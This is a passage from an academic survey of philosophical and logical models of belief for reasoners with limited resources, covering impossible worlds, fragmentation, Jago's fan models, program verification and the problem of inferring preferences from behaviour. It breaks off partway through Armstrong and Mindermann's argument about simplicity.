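The methods above only remove beliefs from those a perfect reasoner would hold, but Doyle pointed out that agents also have beliefs that do not follow from what they have stored. A robot that assumes shops are open on weekdays unless it hears otherwise will believe on Tuesday that the bakery is open, although its information does not entail this. Logic also does not determine which stored beliefs the robot should use when some of them conflict. Doyle proposed that an agent constructs its working beliefs from its stored sentences, choosing the set with the highest expected utility. It does not have to compare all the possible sets, provided that it behaves as if it had chosen the best. This solves both problems but replaces the assumption that the agent reasons perfectly with the assumption that it chooses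 its beliefs perfectly.

### Worlds where logic fails

Hintikka's rule for belief leads to omniscience only if every world an agent considers possible obeys the laws of logic. We can therefore keep the rule and avoid omniscience by adding impossible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* lists several definitions of them, including ways things could not have been and worlds where the laws of logic fail. Suppose a mathematician believes the axioms of arithmetic but has no opinion on Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture follows from the axioms, it is true in every possible world where they are true. We can represent her uncertainty by adding an impossible world where the axioms are true and the conjecture is not.

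The most permissive version counts any set of sentences as a world. One world might contain only "it is raining", "it is not raining" and "every even number is odd". An agent can then believe any sentence without believing any of its consequences. For example, it can believe that it is sunny and windy without believing that it is sunny. The agent is no longer omniscient, but it has also lost the ability to reason.

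Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, points out a further problem. Philosophers often identify the meaning of a sentence with the set of worlds where it is true, because this shows how the meanings of sentences are related. In ordinary possible-worlds models, for example, the set for "it is sunny and windy" lies inside the set for "it is sunny". If any set of sentences can be a world, these relations disappear. The worlds where a sentence is true are then just the sets of sentences that contain it, so we could have modelled belief with a list of believed sentences instead. Elliott (2019), in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, finds a related problem for degrees of belief. Once a probabilistic model includes impossible worlds, most of the propositions we can construct from them are in an important sense inexpressible.

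Lewis described the missing middle ground in a letter to the philosopher Graham Priest. He found that he could reason about subtly impossible situations but rejected a supposition if it led to a blatant impossibility, and he did not understand how to distinguish the two. A suitable model would include worlds where a hard theorem is false and exclude those where it is both raining and not raining.

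### Why easy steps add up to omniscience

The seemingly natural requirement that an agent believe whatever follows from its beliefs by one easy step brings back omniscience, even if nothing is required about harder consequences. Suppose someone starting an easy Sudoku puzzle has read the printed digits and believes the rules, which say that each row, column and box must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. One row lacks only a 7, so by one easy step she believes that a 7 goes in the gap. With that 7 in place, another easy step gives a digit in the next column. The requirement applies to her new beliefs as well as her old ones, so she believes the second digit too and, through perhaps fifty such steps, the complete solution, all before she has filled in a single digit.

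The general argument has the same form:

1. Suppose *q* follows from an agent's beliefs by a chain of easy steps with intermediate conclusions *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on.
2. The agent believes the premises, so by the requirement it believes *q*₁.
3. It now believes *q*₁ as well as the premises, so it believes *q*₂.
4. Repeating this for each step, we find that it believes *q*.

If the easy steps include all the rules of a complete proof system, a chain of easy steps leads from an agent's beliefs to each of their logical consequences. An agent that is not logically omniscient must therefore miss at least one easy consequence of what it believes. Bjerring and Skipper stress that this argument does not depend on any particular theory of belief. It concerns the beliefs themselves, so changing the definition of a world does not avoid it.

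Nor does it help to use degrees of belief. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, consider a chain of sentences A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ in which each obviously entails the next. If an agent is never more confident of a sentence than of something it obviously entails, its degrees of belief satisfy

P(A₁) ≤ P(A₂) ≤ … ≤ P(Aₙ).

If A₁ entails Aₙ, a perfect reasoner must be at least as confident of Aₙ as of A₁, however hard the entailment is to see. If it gives A₁ a probability of 0.9, it cannot give Aₙ a probability of 0.5.

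In 2013 Bjerring proved a related result about complete worlds, which contain, for each sentence, either that sentence or its negation. He called a contradiction blatant if at most one step of reasoning exposes it, and subtle if it takes more. He showed that every complete impossible world contains a blatant contradiction, so Lewis's subtly impossible worlds cannot be complete.

Imagine trying to build a subtly impossible world that contains four sentences:

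- A barge is passing.
- The bridge is working.
- If a barge is passing, then if the bridge is working, it is up.
- The bridge is not up.

These sentences are contradictory, but it takes two steps to show it. The first step gives "if the bridge is working, it is up", and the second gives "the bridge is up". A complete world must also contain either that conditional or its negation, so we can expose a contradiction in a single step. If it contains the conditional, one step gives "the bridge is up", which contradicts the fourth sentence. If it contains the negation, one step from the first and third sentences gives the conditional, which contradicts the negation.

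To prove the general result, Bjerring in effect used a truth table. Suppose a complete world contains no blatant contradiction. We take the row of the table in which each basic sentence is true exactly when the world contains it, then check longer sentences against that row. The world contains "not A" exactly when it does not contain A, as the table requires. It cannot contain "if A then B" along with A and "not B", because one application of *modus ponens* would expose the contradiction. If it contains the negation of "if A then B", it must contain both A and "not B", since Bjerring's rules derive these in one step. The world therefore agrees with the row on every sentence, so all its sentences can be true together and the world is possible.

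The exact number of steps depends on which rules count as single steps, but in most standard systems a few are enough. Bjerring thought the most promising solution was to allow incomplete worlds. The four sentences about the bridge can form such a world, and no single step exposes the contradiction in it. An agent who considers only such worlds possible will never believe a blatant contradiction, but it may still miss obvious consequences, because a world might contain "it is sunny and windy" and nothing else. If we require every world to contain the easy consequences of its sentences, the Sudoku argument applies inside each world, which will then contain all their consequences.

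### Dividing the mind into rational parts

Fragmentation avoids the chain argument by giving an agent several sets of beliefs. Lewis explained his inconsistent beliefs about Nassau Street this way, and Stalnaker developed the idea in *Inquiry* (1984). Each fragment is consistent and deductively closed, but someone can believe A in one fragment and B in another without believing "A and B" in either. Elga and Rayo mention Andy Egan's suggestion that fragmentation may be indispensable to creatures whose senses immediately produce beliefs that are sometimes false. For instance, if a stick in water looks bent and we at once believe that it is, it is useful if the error doesn't immediately spread to our other beliefs about sticks.

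Elga and Rayo turned the idea into a decision theory. In their first example, John Watson must solve a hard logic problem by noon or Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb. With seconds left, Watson learns that he can read the answer on a nearby note with a little extra effort. Looking would be sensible, but standard decision theory implies that he should not bother, because it treats him as already certain of the answer, which is a logical truth. Dropping the rules of probability altogether would avoid this result, but then we could not criticise Watson for being more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny.

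They therefore give an agent a table that pairs each type of situation with a coherent set of degrees of belief. For example, suppose two people are doing a crossword that asks for a six-letter word ending in MT. Both know how to spell "dreamt", and both would say yes if asked whether it ends in MT. One fills in the answer at once, while the other can't think of it. The second person's table has one row for situations where he has "dreamt" in mind, in which he is confident that it fits, and another for situations where he doesn't. In each situation, he should choose the action with the highest expected utility according to the degrees of belief in the row for that situation. An agent whose table has only one row is the perfectly rational agent of standard theory.

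With more than one row, the chain of inequalities can fail. Suppose an agent gives A₁ and A₂ a probability of 0.9 each when comparing them, but gives A₂ and A₃ 0.4 each when comparing those. It respects each easy step while attending to it, but its confidence in A₂ changes between comparisons, so it can be more confident of A₁ than of A₃. In Elga and Rayo's theory, more of the obvious logical information becomes available as the agent's attention shifts. The agent can also use expected utility to decide what to think about next.

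Fragmentation explains failures to remember something or to combine two pieces of information, as well as contradictions between beliefs that people use on different occasions. It is much less convincing when someone has all the premises in front of her. Jago (2013) describes a student who believes some premises, writes them all on one page and tries to derive a theorem from them. Because she is considering the premises together, they should belong to the same fragment, which already contains all their consequences, including the theorem. Fragmentation would then imply that her only hard task was to bring the premises together. In reality, she could easily join them with "and" and still need hours to find the proof.

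Stalnaker combined fragmentation with a claim about language. In possible-worlds models, every theorem is true in all worlds, so the student cannot be ignorant of what the theorem says, but she may not know that the sentence on her page expresses a truth. That is odd if she understands every word and how the words fit together. Bjerring is among those who think the combined strategy has serious problems. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from another approach to limited access to information, which concerns how agents process their representations. The student seems to fit the second approach better, because she lacks the result of some work on sentences she can already see.

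The modeller also has to decide which situations get their own rows in the table. With too few rows, she will miss some of the agent's failures. Elga and Rayo acknowledge the worry that, with too many, the table merely lists what the agent does in each situation and no longer explains anything. Fragmentation is therefore a rule for weakening the perfect reasoner only if the modeller can say in advance where one fragment ends and another begins.

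### Vague limits and reasoning over time

In a 2013 reply, Jago accepted the chain argument and asked why its conclusion seems so strange. Somewhere between the axioms and the hard theorem, an agent must fail to know an easy consequence of what she knows. Jago calls this an epistemic oversight. Yet if we say that, at a particular step, she knows the premises but not the conclusion, we seem to accuse her of irrationality.

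Jago argues that it is never determinate that an agent misses a particular easy consequence of what she determinately knows. She must have oversights somewhere, but we can never rationally assert that a given step is one of them. He compares this to asking how many sweets a party guest can take before counting as greedy. Taking three is clearly not greedy and taking a thousand clearly is, but nobody can say which sweet makes the difference. Jago gives a formal model in which it is vague which worlds an agent considers possible, and proves that its agents have no determinate oversights.

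Bjerring and Skipper offer a counterexample in which a simple machine stores *p*₁ and a series of conditionals, "if *p*₁ then *p*₂", "if *p*₂ then *p*₃" and so on. The machine can apply *modus ponens* only once, so *p*₂ is the only easy consequence of its beliefs. Because the machine is not omniscient, it must miss an easy consequence. This can only be *p*₂, so it does not seem vague which consequence the machine misses.

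Jago could reply that the machine already believes *p*₂ implicitly, because it would say yes if we asked. He treats such answers as a good but fallible test of belief, since we all believe many things we have never considered, such as that the world won't end before next week. If the machine already believes whatever it would immediately say yes to, the counterexample fails. But Bjerring and Skipper also describe a more capable agent, which says yes to every easy consequence we ask about. By Jago's test, each answer is evidence that the agent has the belief, yet the chain argument implies that it lacked at least one of these beliefs. Calling this oversight indeterminate does not explain how the agent answers every question correctly.

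They explain it by separating what an agent believes from what it can come to believe. They write ⟨*n*⟩B*q* for "the agent believes *q* after some *n* steps of reasoning" and prove that

if *q* follows from *p*₁, …, *p*ₖ in *n* steps, and the agent believes *p*₁, …, *p*ₖ, then ⟨*n*⟩B*q*.

In the Sudoku puzzle, the solver does not yet believe that a 7 goes in the gap, but she can believe it after one step. She can reach the next digit after two steps and the complete solution after fifty. If she can reach *p* in one step and "if *p* then *q*" in two, she can reach *q* in four, because she also needs a step to combine them. The chain argument no longer leads to omniscience, since the steps add up and each one uses some of her limited resources. Mai (2024) has developed a similar logic, which also represents an agent's beliefs as changing over time.

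Bjerring and Skipper's logic is the most successful of the replies, because its agent can reason competently without being omniscient. They allow an impossible world for every incomplete or inconsistent set of sentences, and they represent reasoning by adding sentences to these sets one inference at a time. However, the worlds add little, because we could count inferences in the same way starting from a plain list of the agent's beliefs, as Jago's fan models do. The logic also describes only what an agent could infer in *n* steps. A person with a hundred beliefs can take thousands of different first steps, most of them useless, so to predict what she will infer we also need to know which steps she is likely to take.

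### What the idealisation is still good for

A defender of perfect rationality can also use the chain argument. Requiring beliefs to be closed under a complete set of easy steps amounts to requiring full deductive closure, so anyone who wants a simple closure rule for beliefs at a single moment has a reason to choose the full ideal. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience*, argues that rationality does require logical omniscience and that our everyday judgements are consistent with this. We can excuse the student for missing a theorem and still say that he falls short of the ideal. But this defends omniscience as a standard for evaluating his beliefs, and does not show that he has the beliefs an ideal reasoner would have.

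The ideal is also harmless when "knows" describes information that a machine carries, whether or not the machine can use it. Engineers who design networks may say that one computer knows a file has arrived at another if this is true in every state of the network compatible with the first computer's memory. What a computer knows in this sense is deductively closed by definition, and nobody expects the computer to derive all the consequences. Jago notes in *Rule-based and Resource-bounded* that several logicians consider omniscience unproblematic for such systems but accept that it is inappropriate for modelling agents with limited resources.

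Jago keeps deductive closure for an agent's commitments, but not in its classical form. In classical logic, Lewis's contradictory beliefs about Nassau Street would have committed him to every claim, including that the moon is made of cheese. To avoid this, Jago suggests a logic in which contradictions do not entail everything and conclusions must be relevant to their premises.

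## Building beliefs up from limited reasoning

Jago's own method works in the opposite direction, first crediting an agent with no ability to reason and then adding inferences until the resulting beliefs explain what the agent does. He set it out in two versions of *Belief and Bounded Rationality* in the spring of 2006. The University of Nottingham's repository lists the paper as not peer reviewed, but he later published the formal theory behind it in a journal.

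### Minimal beliefs and commitments

An interpreter who follows the method takes three steps:

1. Ascribe the sentences that the agent's actions and stated opinions show it to assent to.
2. Add the everyday truths for which the agent's experience is direct evidence.
3. Add what the agent can infer from all these within its limits.

Jago gives the example of a driver who looks at an empty parking bay. By the second step, she believes that her car is not there. She doesn't believe that someone has stolen it until the third step, because she has to infer this from the empty bay, her memory of parking there and her general belief that cars don't move by themselves.

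In another of his examples, a woman believes that black clouds usually mean rain and that umbrellas keep people dry. She sees black clouds and wants to stay dry. We can explain why she takes an umbrella by attributing a couple of easy inferences to her, without supposing that she believes every tautology or could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

The first two steps yield the agent's minimal beliefs, which are the least we should ascribe to it. The most we should ascribe to it are its commitments, which Jago still describes using the ideal of perfect rationality. For example, a student who accepts the axioms of arithmetic is committed to theorems with hundred-page proofs, but probably believes only the axioms and a few easy theorems.

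In his revised version, Jago defined the second step more exactly, using Quine's notion of an observation sentence, which is one that any competent speaker who witnessed the same event would assent to. "The man in front of me is in pain" counts, and so does "the man in that room said that the bridge is closed". "John said that the bridge is closed" does not, because some witnesses would not recognise John. Observation sentences also have to be simple. Adding a long, irrelevant clause to "it is raining" could produce a logically equivalent sentence, but some witnesses to the rain would not assent to it. This restriction prevents perception from reintroducing deductive closure.

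Jago described beliefs with sentences, although many philosophers use sets of possible worlds. In his main example, a train passenger is annoyed by a ringing phone and looks round for its owner before realising that it is her own. Everyone in the carriage may believe that the phone belongs to the passenger in seat 12A, but only she blushes and hurries to her luggage. To explain why, we need the sentence she would use herself, "it's my phone ringing". Sentences also allow finer distinctions than worlds do. Fermat's Last Theorem and "1 + 1 = 2" are true in the same possible worlds, but many people believe the second and have no opinion on the first.

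### Fan models

A fan model represents the third step as a tree. The points of the tree, called states, are stages that the agent's reasoning could reach, and each state has a set of sentences as its labels. The labels of the root are the agent's minimal beliefs. An arrow leads from state *s* to state *u* when a single inference would take the agent from one to the other, so that

V(u) = V(s) ∪ {φ},

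where V(s) is the set of sentences at *s*, and φ is a new conclusion that one of the agent's rules yields from them. The tree branches wherever the agent could infer more than one thing next. The sentences at a state need not be consistent or deductively closed. When no inference is left to make, the next state simply repeats the last one.

The modeller then chooses a depth δ and ascribes to the agent every sentence that labels some state δ steps from the root. Write Bφ for "φ is among the sentences at this state" and ◇ for "after some possible next step". The definition is then:

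The agent believes φ if and only if ◇…◇Bφ, with δ diamonds, is true at the root.

Jago pictured a fan lying over the tree, with its sides along the outermost branches and its bottom edge cutting across every branch at depth δ. To find δ, the modeller looks for the smallest set of sentences that would explain the agent's behaviour, given its desires. She then finds the state nearest the root that is labelled with all of these sentences and counts the steps from the root to that state.

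Suppose the delivery robot's only rule is *modus ponens*, and that it has four minimal beliefs: p, p→q, q→r and r→s. Let p be "a barge is passing", q "the drawbridge is up", r "the stone bridge is the quicker way" and s "there is a queue at the stone bridge". (When the stone bridge is quicker, everyone else in town goes there too.) The robot can make only one new inference at each state, so the tree has a single branch.

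| Depth | Sentence added | What the robot believes if δ has this value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | p and the three conditionals |
| 1 | q | The above, and that the drawbridge is up |
| 2 | r | The above, and that the stone bridge is quicker |
| 3 | s | The above, and that there is a queue there |

If the robot wants to be quick and turns off towards the stone bridge, r explains the detour, so δ is 2. At that depth the robot believes r but not s. We can therefore expect it to take the detour without allowing extra time for the queue. A perfect reasoner with the same information would have allowed for the queue.

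With more than one branch, the definition gives an odd result. Let the minimal beliefs be a, c, a→b and c→d, where a is "it is raining", b "the cobbles are slippery", c "it is Sunday" and d "the bakery is closed". The robot can infer either b or d first, so two states lie one step from the root, one containing b but not d and the other containing d but not b. At depth 1, the robot believes b and also believes d, because each is in one of these states, but neither state contains both. In symbols, ◇Bb and ◇Bd are true at the root while ◇(Bb ∧ Bd) is false.

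The result is reasonable if we treat a belief as something the agent would assent to when asked. Given time for one inference, the robot could answer either "are the cobbles slippery?" or "is the bakery closed?", whichever we asked. But we can mispredict an action that depends on both beliefs. Suppose the robot should stay in its depot if the cobbles are slippery and the bakery is closed, and otherwise set out. A modeller who reads b and d off the fan at depth 1 will expect it to stay, but a robot with time for only one inference will set out. The problem grows with the number of topics, since a robot with a hundred such pairs of minimal beliefs gets a hundred new beliefs at depth 1 from a single inference. If we replace c→d with c→¬b, the robot even believes both b and its negation at depth 1, although no state it can reach in one step contains both.

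Jago's formula has the same form as the one Bjerring and Skipper later used for what an agent *could come to* believe after *n* steps. Jago reads it as describing what the agent already believes, but the second example gives a reason to prefer Bjerring and Skipper's reading. In *Rule-based and Resource-bounded*, Jago himself distinguished what an agent believes from what it could come to believe. An agent believes only the sentences in its memory at the time, and the logic describes what it can believe later and what it must believe later. His example is a shop's program with two rules: customers who have spent more than 1,000 are premium customers, and premium customers get 10% off any product. Jones has spent enough, and the shop sells a laptop and a pair of sunglasses. The program must first infer that Jones is a premium customer. It then infers the discounts on the laptop and the sunglasses,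 in either order. So it *can* infer the laptop discount in two steps, but it is *certain* to have done so only after three.

Jago also proved that such an agent's lines of reasoning always converge. Any two that start from the same state and have the same length can be continued until they contain the same beliefs. In the second example, the branches that begin with b and with d meet at depth 2. The lines converge because the agent never withdraws a conclusion, which is also a limitation of the theory. *Belief and Bounded Rationality* allows for inductive reasoning, in which an agent might conclude that the bakery is open and later change its mind. But an arrow in a fan model can only add a sentence. Jago suggested letting some rules delete sentences from memory, in which case the order of inferences would matter.

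### Relevance, vague boundaries and the choice of rules

Jago had objected to downward revision because people reason much further on some subjects than on others, and a single depth for every subject invites the same objection. He answered it by restricting which branches count. The modeller arranges all sentences in a network, where a shorter path between two sentences makes them more relevant to each other. She then chooses a maximum distance from the sentences at the state that explains the agent's behaviour, and ignores any branch on which the agent infers a sentence beyond that distance. Suppose a woman puts on high heels, checks the weather and changes into flat shoes. A branch on which she infers that murder is wrong and then that she should avoid heels on icy days contains an irrelevant step, so the modeller ignores it.

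As Jago words the restriction, it excludes too little. The sentences at the explanatory state include all the minimal beliefs, because inferences only add to them. In the second robot example, the state that explains why the robot slows down on the cobbles contains b, but it also contains c→d. The sentence d is surely close to c→d in any sensible network, so the restriction allows the inference about the bakery. We could repair this by measuring distance only from the sentences that do the explaining, in this case b. However, the repaired restriction is all or nothing. If we use it to explain a number theorist's work on a theorem, we credit her with forty steps of reasoning about numbers and none about tax, although she can surely manage one or two. Jago also doesn't say how to construct the network. Without some independent way to construct it, the modeller may end up pruning beliefs as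 she pleases, which was Jago's complaint about Dennett.

The first robot example raises a different worry, because at depth 2 the robot believes r and r→s but not s, and it seems strange to say that anyone believes φ and "if φ then ψ" but not ψ. Jago compares this to a row of patches that runs from dark red to light orange. Neighbouring patches look so alike that it seems wrong to call one red and the next orange, yet the ends of the row clearly differ. Similarly, one inference barely changes an agent's beliefs, but a long chain can change them a great deal. Someone with a practical purpose may still draw a sharp line between red and orange, and Jago thinks an interpreter may do the same for belief, depending on what she wants to predict.

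The comparison fits people better than programs. We often can't say exactly how many steps ahead a friend has thought, but an engineer can check whether the robot's memory contains s, and this matters in practice if the robot's time estimate depends on s. For her, the description "believes r and r→s but not s" is accurate, and its oddness is no reason to avoid it.

The depth also has meaning only relative to a set of rules. If the modeller allowed every valid argument as a rule, each of the agent's commitments would follow from its minimal beliefs in a single step, and an agent with a depth of 1 would be logically omniscient. Jago therefore suggests choosing the rules so that inferences people find harder take more steps. For example, many people find *modus tollens* ("if A then B; not B; so not A") harder than *modus ponens*. In a standard system that has *modus ponens* but not *modus tollens*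 as a basic rule, deriving the conditional that corresponds to *modus tollens*, (p→q)→(¬q→¬p), takes seven steps. Jago acknowledges that this represents the difference in difficulty without explaining it, since a system with *modus tollens* as the basic rule would make *modus ponens* harder.

### Konolige's deduction model and the checking of programs

Konolige (1984), in *A Deduction Model of Belief and Its Logics*, based his deduction model on the design of many AI systems of the time, which stored facts as sentences in a database and used a program to draw some of their consequences.

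Jago's fan starts from much the same materials but also counts the steps of reasoning. In the first robot example, Konolige's robot believes q, r and s because it believes everything that its rules can eventually yield. Jago objects that this describes what an agent would believe given unlimited time and memory. The two models ascribe the same beliefs to the delivery robot if it always finishes its few inferences before it moves off. They ascribe different beliefs when the robot has to act at once, or when its inferences would take a week.

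The two versions of *Belief and Bounded Rationality* also claim a mathematical advantage for fan models. If the agent has a fixed program, the models are decidable, meaning that a procedure can always determine in finite time whether the agent could behave in a given way. The proof, in *Rule-based and Resource-bounded*, concerns programs with a finite list of rules, such as "if a barge is passing, then the drawbridge is up". A program whose rules have *n* different conclusions can make at most *n* new inferences, so its memory can pass through only finitely many stages, and a computer can check them all.

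Jago's proof shows that a modeller can give up perfect rationality without giving up decidability. It doesn't cover every fan model, because an agent with the ordinary rules of logic can go on inferring for ever, from p to "p and p" and then to "p and p and p". Decidability is no advantage over Hintikka's basic logic without quantifiers, which is decidable too. Jago also showed that, with the program fixed, the problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution to such a problem is quick to check, but nobody knows a method of finding one that is fast in every case.

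Engineers can use such logics to test a program before they run it. Suppose a developer must ensure her robot never believes the drawbridge is down while a barge is passing. She describes the forbidden state in the logic and has a computer search for a line of reasoning that leads to it. If the search finds one, she rewrites the program and checks again. But the number of stages can grow quickly. Ten possible conclusions allow up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sets of new beliefs, and twenty allow up to just over a million.

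Alechina, Logan and colleagues (2008), in *Verifying time, memory and communication bounds in systems of reasoning agents*, considered groups of agents that solve problems none of them could solve alone, perhaps because each has only part of the information. A designer may want to know how long such a group will take, how much each agent must remember and how many messages they must exchange. Abdur (2011), in *Verifying requirements for resource-bounded agents*, found that a standard checking program was unlikely to handle problems of a reasonable size, because the agents could do too many things at each step. He reduced the number of possible actions by describing some agents only by their outward behaviour and by using information about the order in which the others would draw their conclusions. He then built both methods into a tool and tried it on three case studies.

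This work is the best support for Jago's claim that perfect rationality is unnecessary "practically", because a designer who assumed perfect reasoners would always conclude that her robots needed no reasoning steps.

### Machines that ascribe beliefs to one another

Robots that cooperate also have to infer what the others believe, and they can go wrong by assuming too much rationality. In *Belief and Incompleteness*, Konolige imagined a conversation between two advanced chess computers. The first learns that the second knows the rules of chess, and it reasons that the rules determine whether White can force a win. The second agrees that it must therefore know the answer, and they conclude that there is no reason to play. Neither machine could search all the possible games, as each could have discovered by trying. They wrongly used a theory of belief in which agents know everything that follows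 from what they know.

A machine can avoid the mistake by simulating the other machine. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) proposed a logic in which an agent forms new beliefs through a finite computation and the modeller can insert different reasoning mechanisms. They showed that if the mechanism meets certain conditions, an agent can reason soundly about another's beliefs by running the other's mechanism itself. This resembles Goldman's account of how people predict one another. A delivery robot with a copy of another robot's program could reason about that robot's beliefs in the same way.

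The simulation also needs the right starting information. *A Logical Theory of Belief Dynamics for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Balbiani, Fernández-Duque and Lorini, 2016) describes two robot assistants, Anne and Bob, who look after a person who signals to them with a coloured lamp. A red light means the person needs help, and a green light means the person is resting and does not want to be disturbed. Anne knows what both colours mean, but Bob knows only what red means. If both see a green light, Anne can infer that she should stay away, but Bob can't, although he reasons as well as she does.

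Like Jago, Balbiani and his co-authors built an agent's explicit beliefs up from perception and inference. Unlike him, they treated the agent's background knowledge as deductively closed, and they identified each explicit belief with the set of situations allowed by that knowledge in which the belief is true. In every situation Anne considers possible, the person needs help whenever the light is red, so "the light is red" and "the light is red and the person needs help" are true in the same situations. Strangely, she therefore believes the whole conjunction as soon as she sees the red light, but she still has to infer that the person needs help. If the labels were sentences, as Jago recommends, she would begin with only "the light is red".

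Alechina, Logan and colleagues, in *Reasoning about other agents' beliefs under bounded resources*, studied agents that have limits of their own and reason about one another. They identified a further problem, that such agents may ascribe beliefs incorrectly. In the example with a, c, a→b and c→d, suppose that one robot knows another's four minimal beliefs and its only rule. After one step, it can't tell whether the other has inferred b or d. If the other robot has plenty of memory, this uncertainty ends after two steps, when it will have inferred both. But if it has room for only one conclusion at a time, it may keep replacing b with d and d with b, and the first robot may never be able to tell which one it currently believes. For agents with limited memory and computing power, ascriptions are therefore not guaranteed to become correct even in the long run. They do become correct if the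 first robot also knows the other's reasoning strategy, for instance that it always applies the first rule on its list.

A limit on reasoning depth and a set of inference rules are therefore not always enough to determine what a bounded agent believes. The interpreter may also need to know which inferences the agent makes first and what it forgets. Assuming perfect rationality is useful mainly because it lets the interpreter ignore all of this.

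### What the method takes for granted

Jago's first step assumes more rationality than it appears to. When a robot turns off towards the stone bridge, we can infer that it "assents" to "the drawbridge is up" only if we assume that it wants to be quick and acts accordingly. When the agent can talk, we have to assume that it is sincere and that we understand its words, which was the problem Davidson's interpreter faced with Kurt. The method limits the rationality of the agent's inferences but has no separate way to limit the rationality of its actions.

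The second step assumes that the agent's senses work and that it correctly conceptualises what it perceives. Suppose dirt on the robot's camera makes a lowered drawbridge look raised, so the robot takes a detour. Any competent witness would assent to "the bridge is down", so the second step ascribes that belief to the robot. The detour, under the first step, suggests that the robot also believes the bridge is up. A state in a fan model can contain both sentences, but the robot has only one of these beliefs. Jago set aside the problem of explaining false beliefs in his first version. An engineer could solve it in this case by treating perception the same way as inference, and ascribing only what this particular camera can register.

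The model needs a similar extension to account for false conclusions. If the minimal beliefs are true and the inference rules are valid, every sentence in the tree is true. But one of Jago's main examples is a beginner at chess who makes a poor move because she believes it is the best one available. She knows the rules of chess and sees the position correctly, so she must have reached this false belief by an inference rule that can fail, perhaps "if I can find no better move, this one is best". Jago allows such rules in principle, but his formal models contain only deductive ones.

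The definition of a fan model allows even fallacious rules, but Jago is reluctant to use them. A student who has heard that he will fail if he doesn't work may work hard and be surprised when he fails. Unless there is strong evidence that the student wrongly inferred "if I work, I will pass", Jago prefers to credit him with the sensible belief that hard work usually leads to a pass. Jago adds that ascribing beliefs depends on a basis of rationality and would lose its point if irrationality were widespread. He is therefore close to Davidson and Dennett on whether ascription needs *some* rationality, and the remaining dispute is over whether it needs perfect rationality.

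The modeller sets the depth δ to fit the behaviour she wants to explain. If the robot takes the detour, she sets δ to 2, and if it also allows for the queue, she sets it to 3. The depth can still help explain behaviour, because a value chosen on one occasion gives predictions about others. Suppose a student finds a four-step proof in his logic exam and the modeller sets his depth to 4. She must then predict that he will find every proof of up to four steps in the next exam. If he misses a three-step proof on the same topic, no single depth fits both results. She can rescue the model by changing the rules or declaring the missed proof irrelevant, but each such change weakens the test.

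Solaki, in *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Resource-Bounded Agents*, reduces this freedom by taking the limits from psychology. In her model, each rule uses a set amount of the agent's limited resources, such as time, memory or attention. In her example, Alice knows that cards with an even number on one side are red on the other. One card shows an 8, so by *modus ponens* its other side is red. Another shows brown, so by *modus tollens* its number is not even. Experiments on people indicate that the second inference takes more effort. Suppose *modus ponens* uses 1 unit, *modus tollens* uses 3, and Alice has 3 units. If she starts with the first card, she has 2 units left and can't work out the second. Solaki observes that the cut-off in her model is no longer arbitrary.

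This answers the objection only in part. The experiments can rank inferences by difficulty for people in general, but the modeller still has to estimate how much capacity Alice has today. Solaki also includes only valid rules, so her agents can stop too early but can't reason fallaciously. And psychologists' measurements of how hard each rule is for people may be quite wrong for a machine, which might apply *modus tollens* as easily as *modus ponens*.

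The modeller can avoid most of this guesswork with a rule-based program, because she can read the sentences in its memory and the rules in its code, and calculate how many inferences it makes per second. A neural network computes its output from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and normally contains no list of sentences or rules. If it produces text, she can still note what it assents to, as she can with a person. But she has to work out its rules, its depth and the order of its inferences from its behaviour, and she can't check her guesses against the program.

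## Whether behaviour can fix beliefs and desires without assuming rationality

An interpreter who can't read an agent's program has to infer the agent's beliefs and desires from its actions, but very different beliefs and desires can produce the same action. A robot turns left at a fork where the left path leads to a coffee stall and the right path to a tea stall. It may want coffee and believe coffee is on the left. It may want tea and believe tea is on the left. Or it may want coffee, believe coffee is on the right, and choose badly.

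Watching the robot for longer rules out some explanations of its behaviour but leaves others. Suppose the stallholders swap places overnight and the robot turns right the next morning. It isn't just fond of turning left, but it may still want tea and mistake the coffee stall for the tea stall. If it buys a cup of coffee, it may believe that the cup contains tea. It may also choose badly every time, given what it believes and wants. We can rule out bad choices by assuming that the robot acts sensibly on its beliefs, and mistakes by assuming that it sees what is in front of it. Davidson and Lewis made assumptions of both kinds. The main reason to think we need some such assumption is that, without one, every combination of beliefs and desires fits whatever the agent does.

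### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this argument into a theorem. They describe an agent using three mathematical objects:

- The **policy** π gives the agent's action in every situation.
- The **reward function** R gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, which represents how much the agent wants it.
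- The **planner** p takes a reward function and returns a policy. It represents everything that comes between the agent's desires and its actions, including biases, lapses and false beliefs.

A pair (p, R) is compatible with the agent's behaviour if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the interpreter already knows the whole policy, so she has nothing more to learn from observing the agent. They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π.

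Suppose the robot at the fork turns towards the coffee on clear days and towards the tea in fog. All of these pairs fit its behaviour perfectly:

| What the robot wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Coffee | It chooses sensibly on clear days and confuses the paths in fog. |
| To avoid coffee | It chooses sensibly in fog and confuses the paths on clear days. |
| Nothing (every reward is 0) | It follows a fixed list of turns, whatever it wants. |
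| To make exactly the turns it makes (reward 1 for each, 0 for any other) | It takes the action with the highest immediate reward. |
| To avoid exactly the turns it makes (reward −1 for each, 0 for any other) | It takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. |

Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like those in the last three rows degenerate. We can construct them for any policy without knowing anything else about the agent.

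The theorem is about desires, but the same construction works for beliefs. We can divide the planner into a set of beliefs and a rule for acting on beliefs and desires. If we place no limits on the rule, the actions it produces need not depend on either, so any beliefs and any desires are compatible with any policy.

### Why simplicity does not exclude the strange explanations

Scientists often have several hypotheses that fit their data and prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They argued as follows that simplicity does not exclude the degenerate pairs:

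1. Take any pair (p, R) that fits the policy, including the true one. A program that outputs this pair needs only a short addition to output the policy, namely an instruction to apply p to R.
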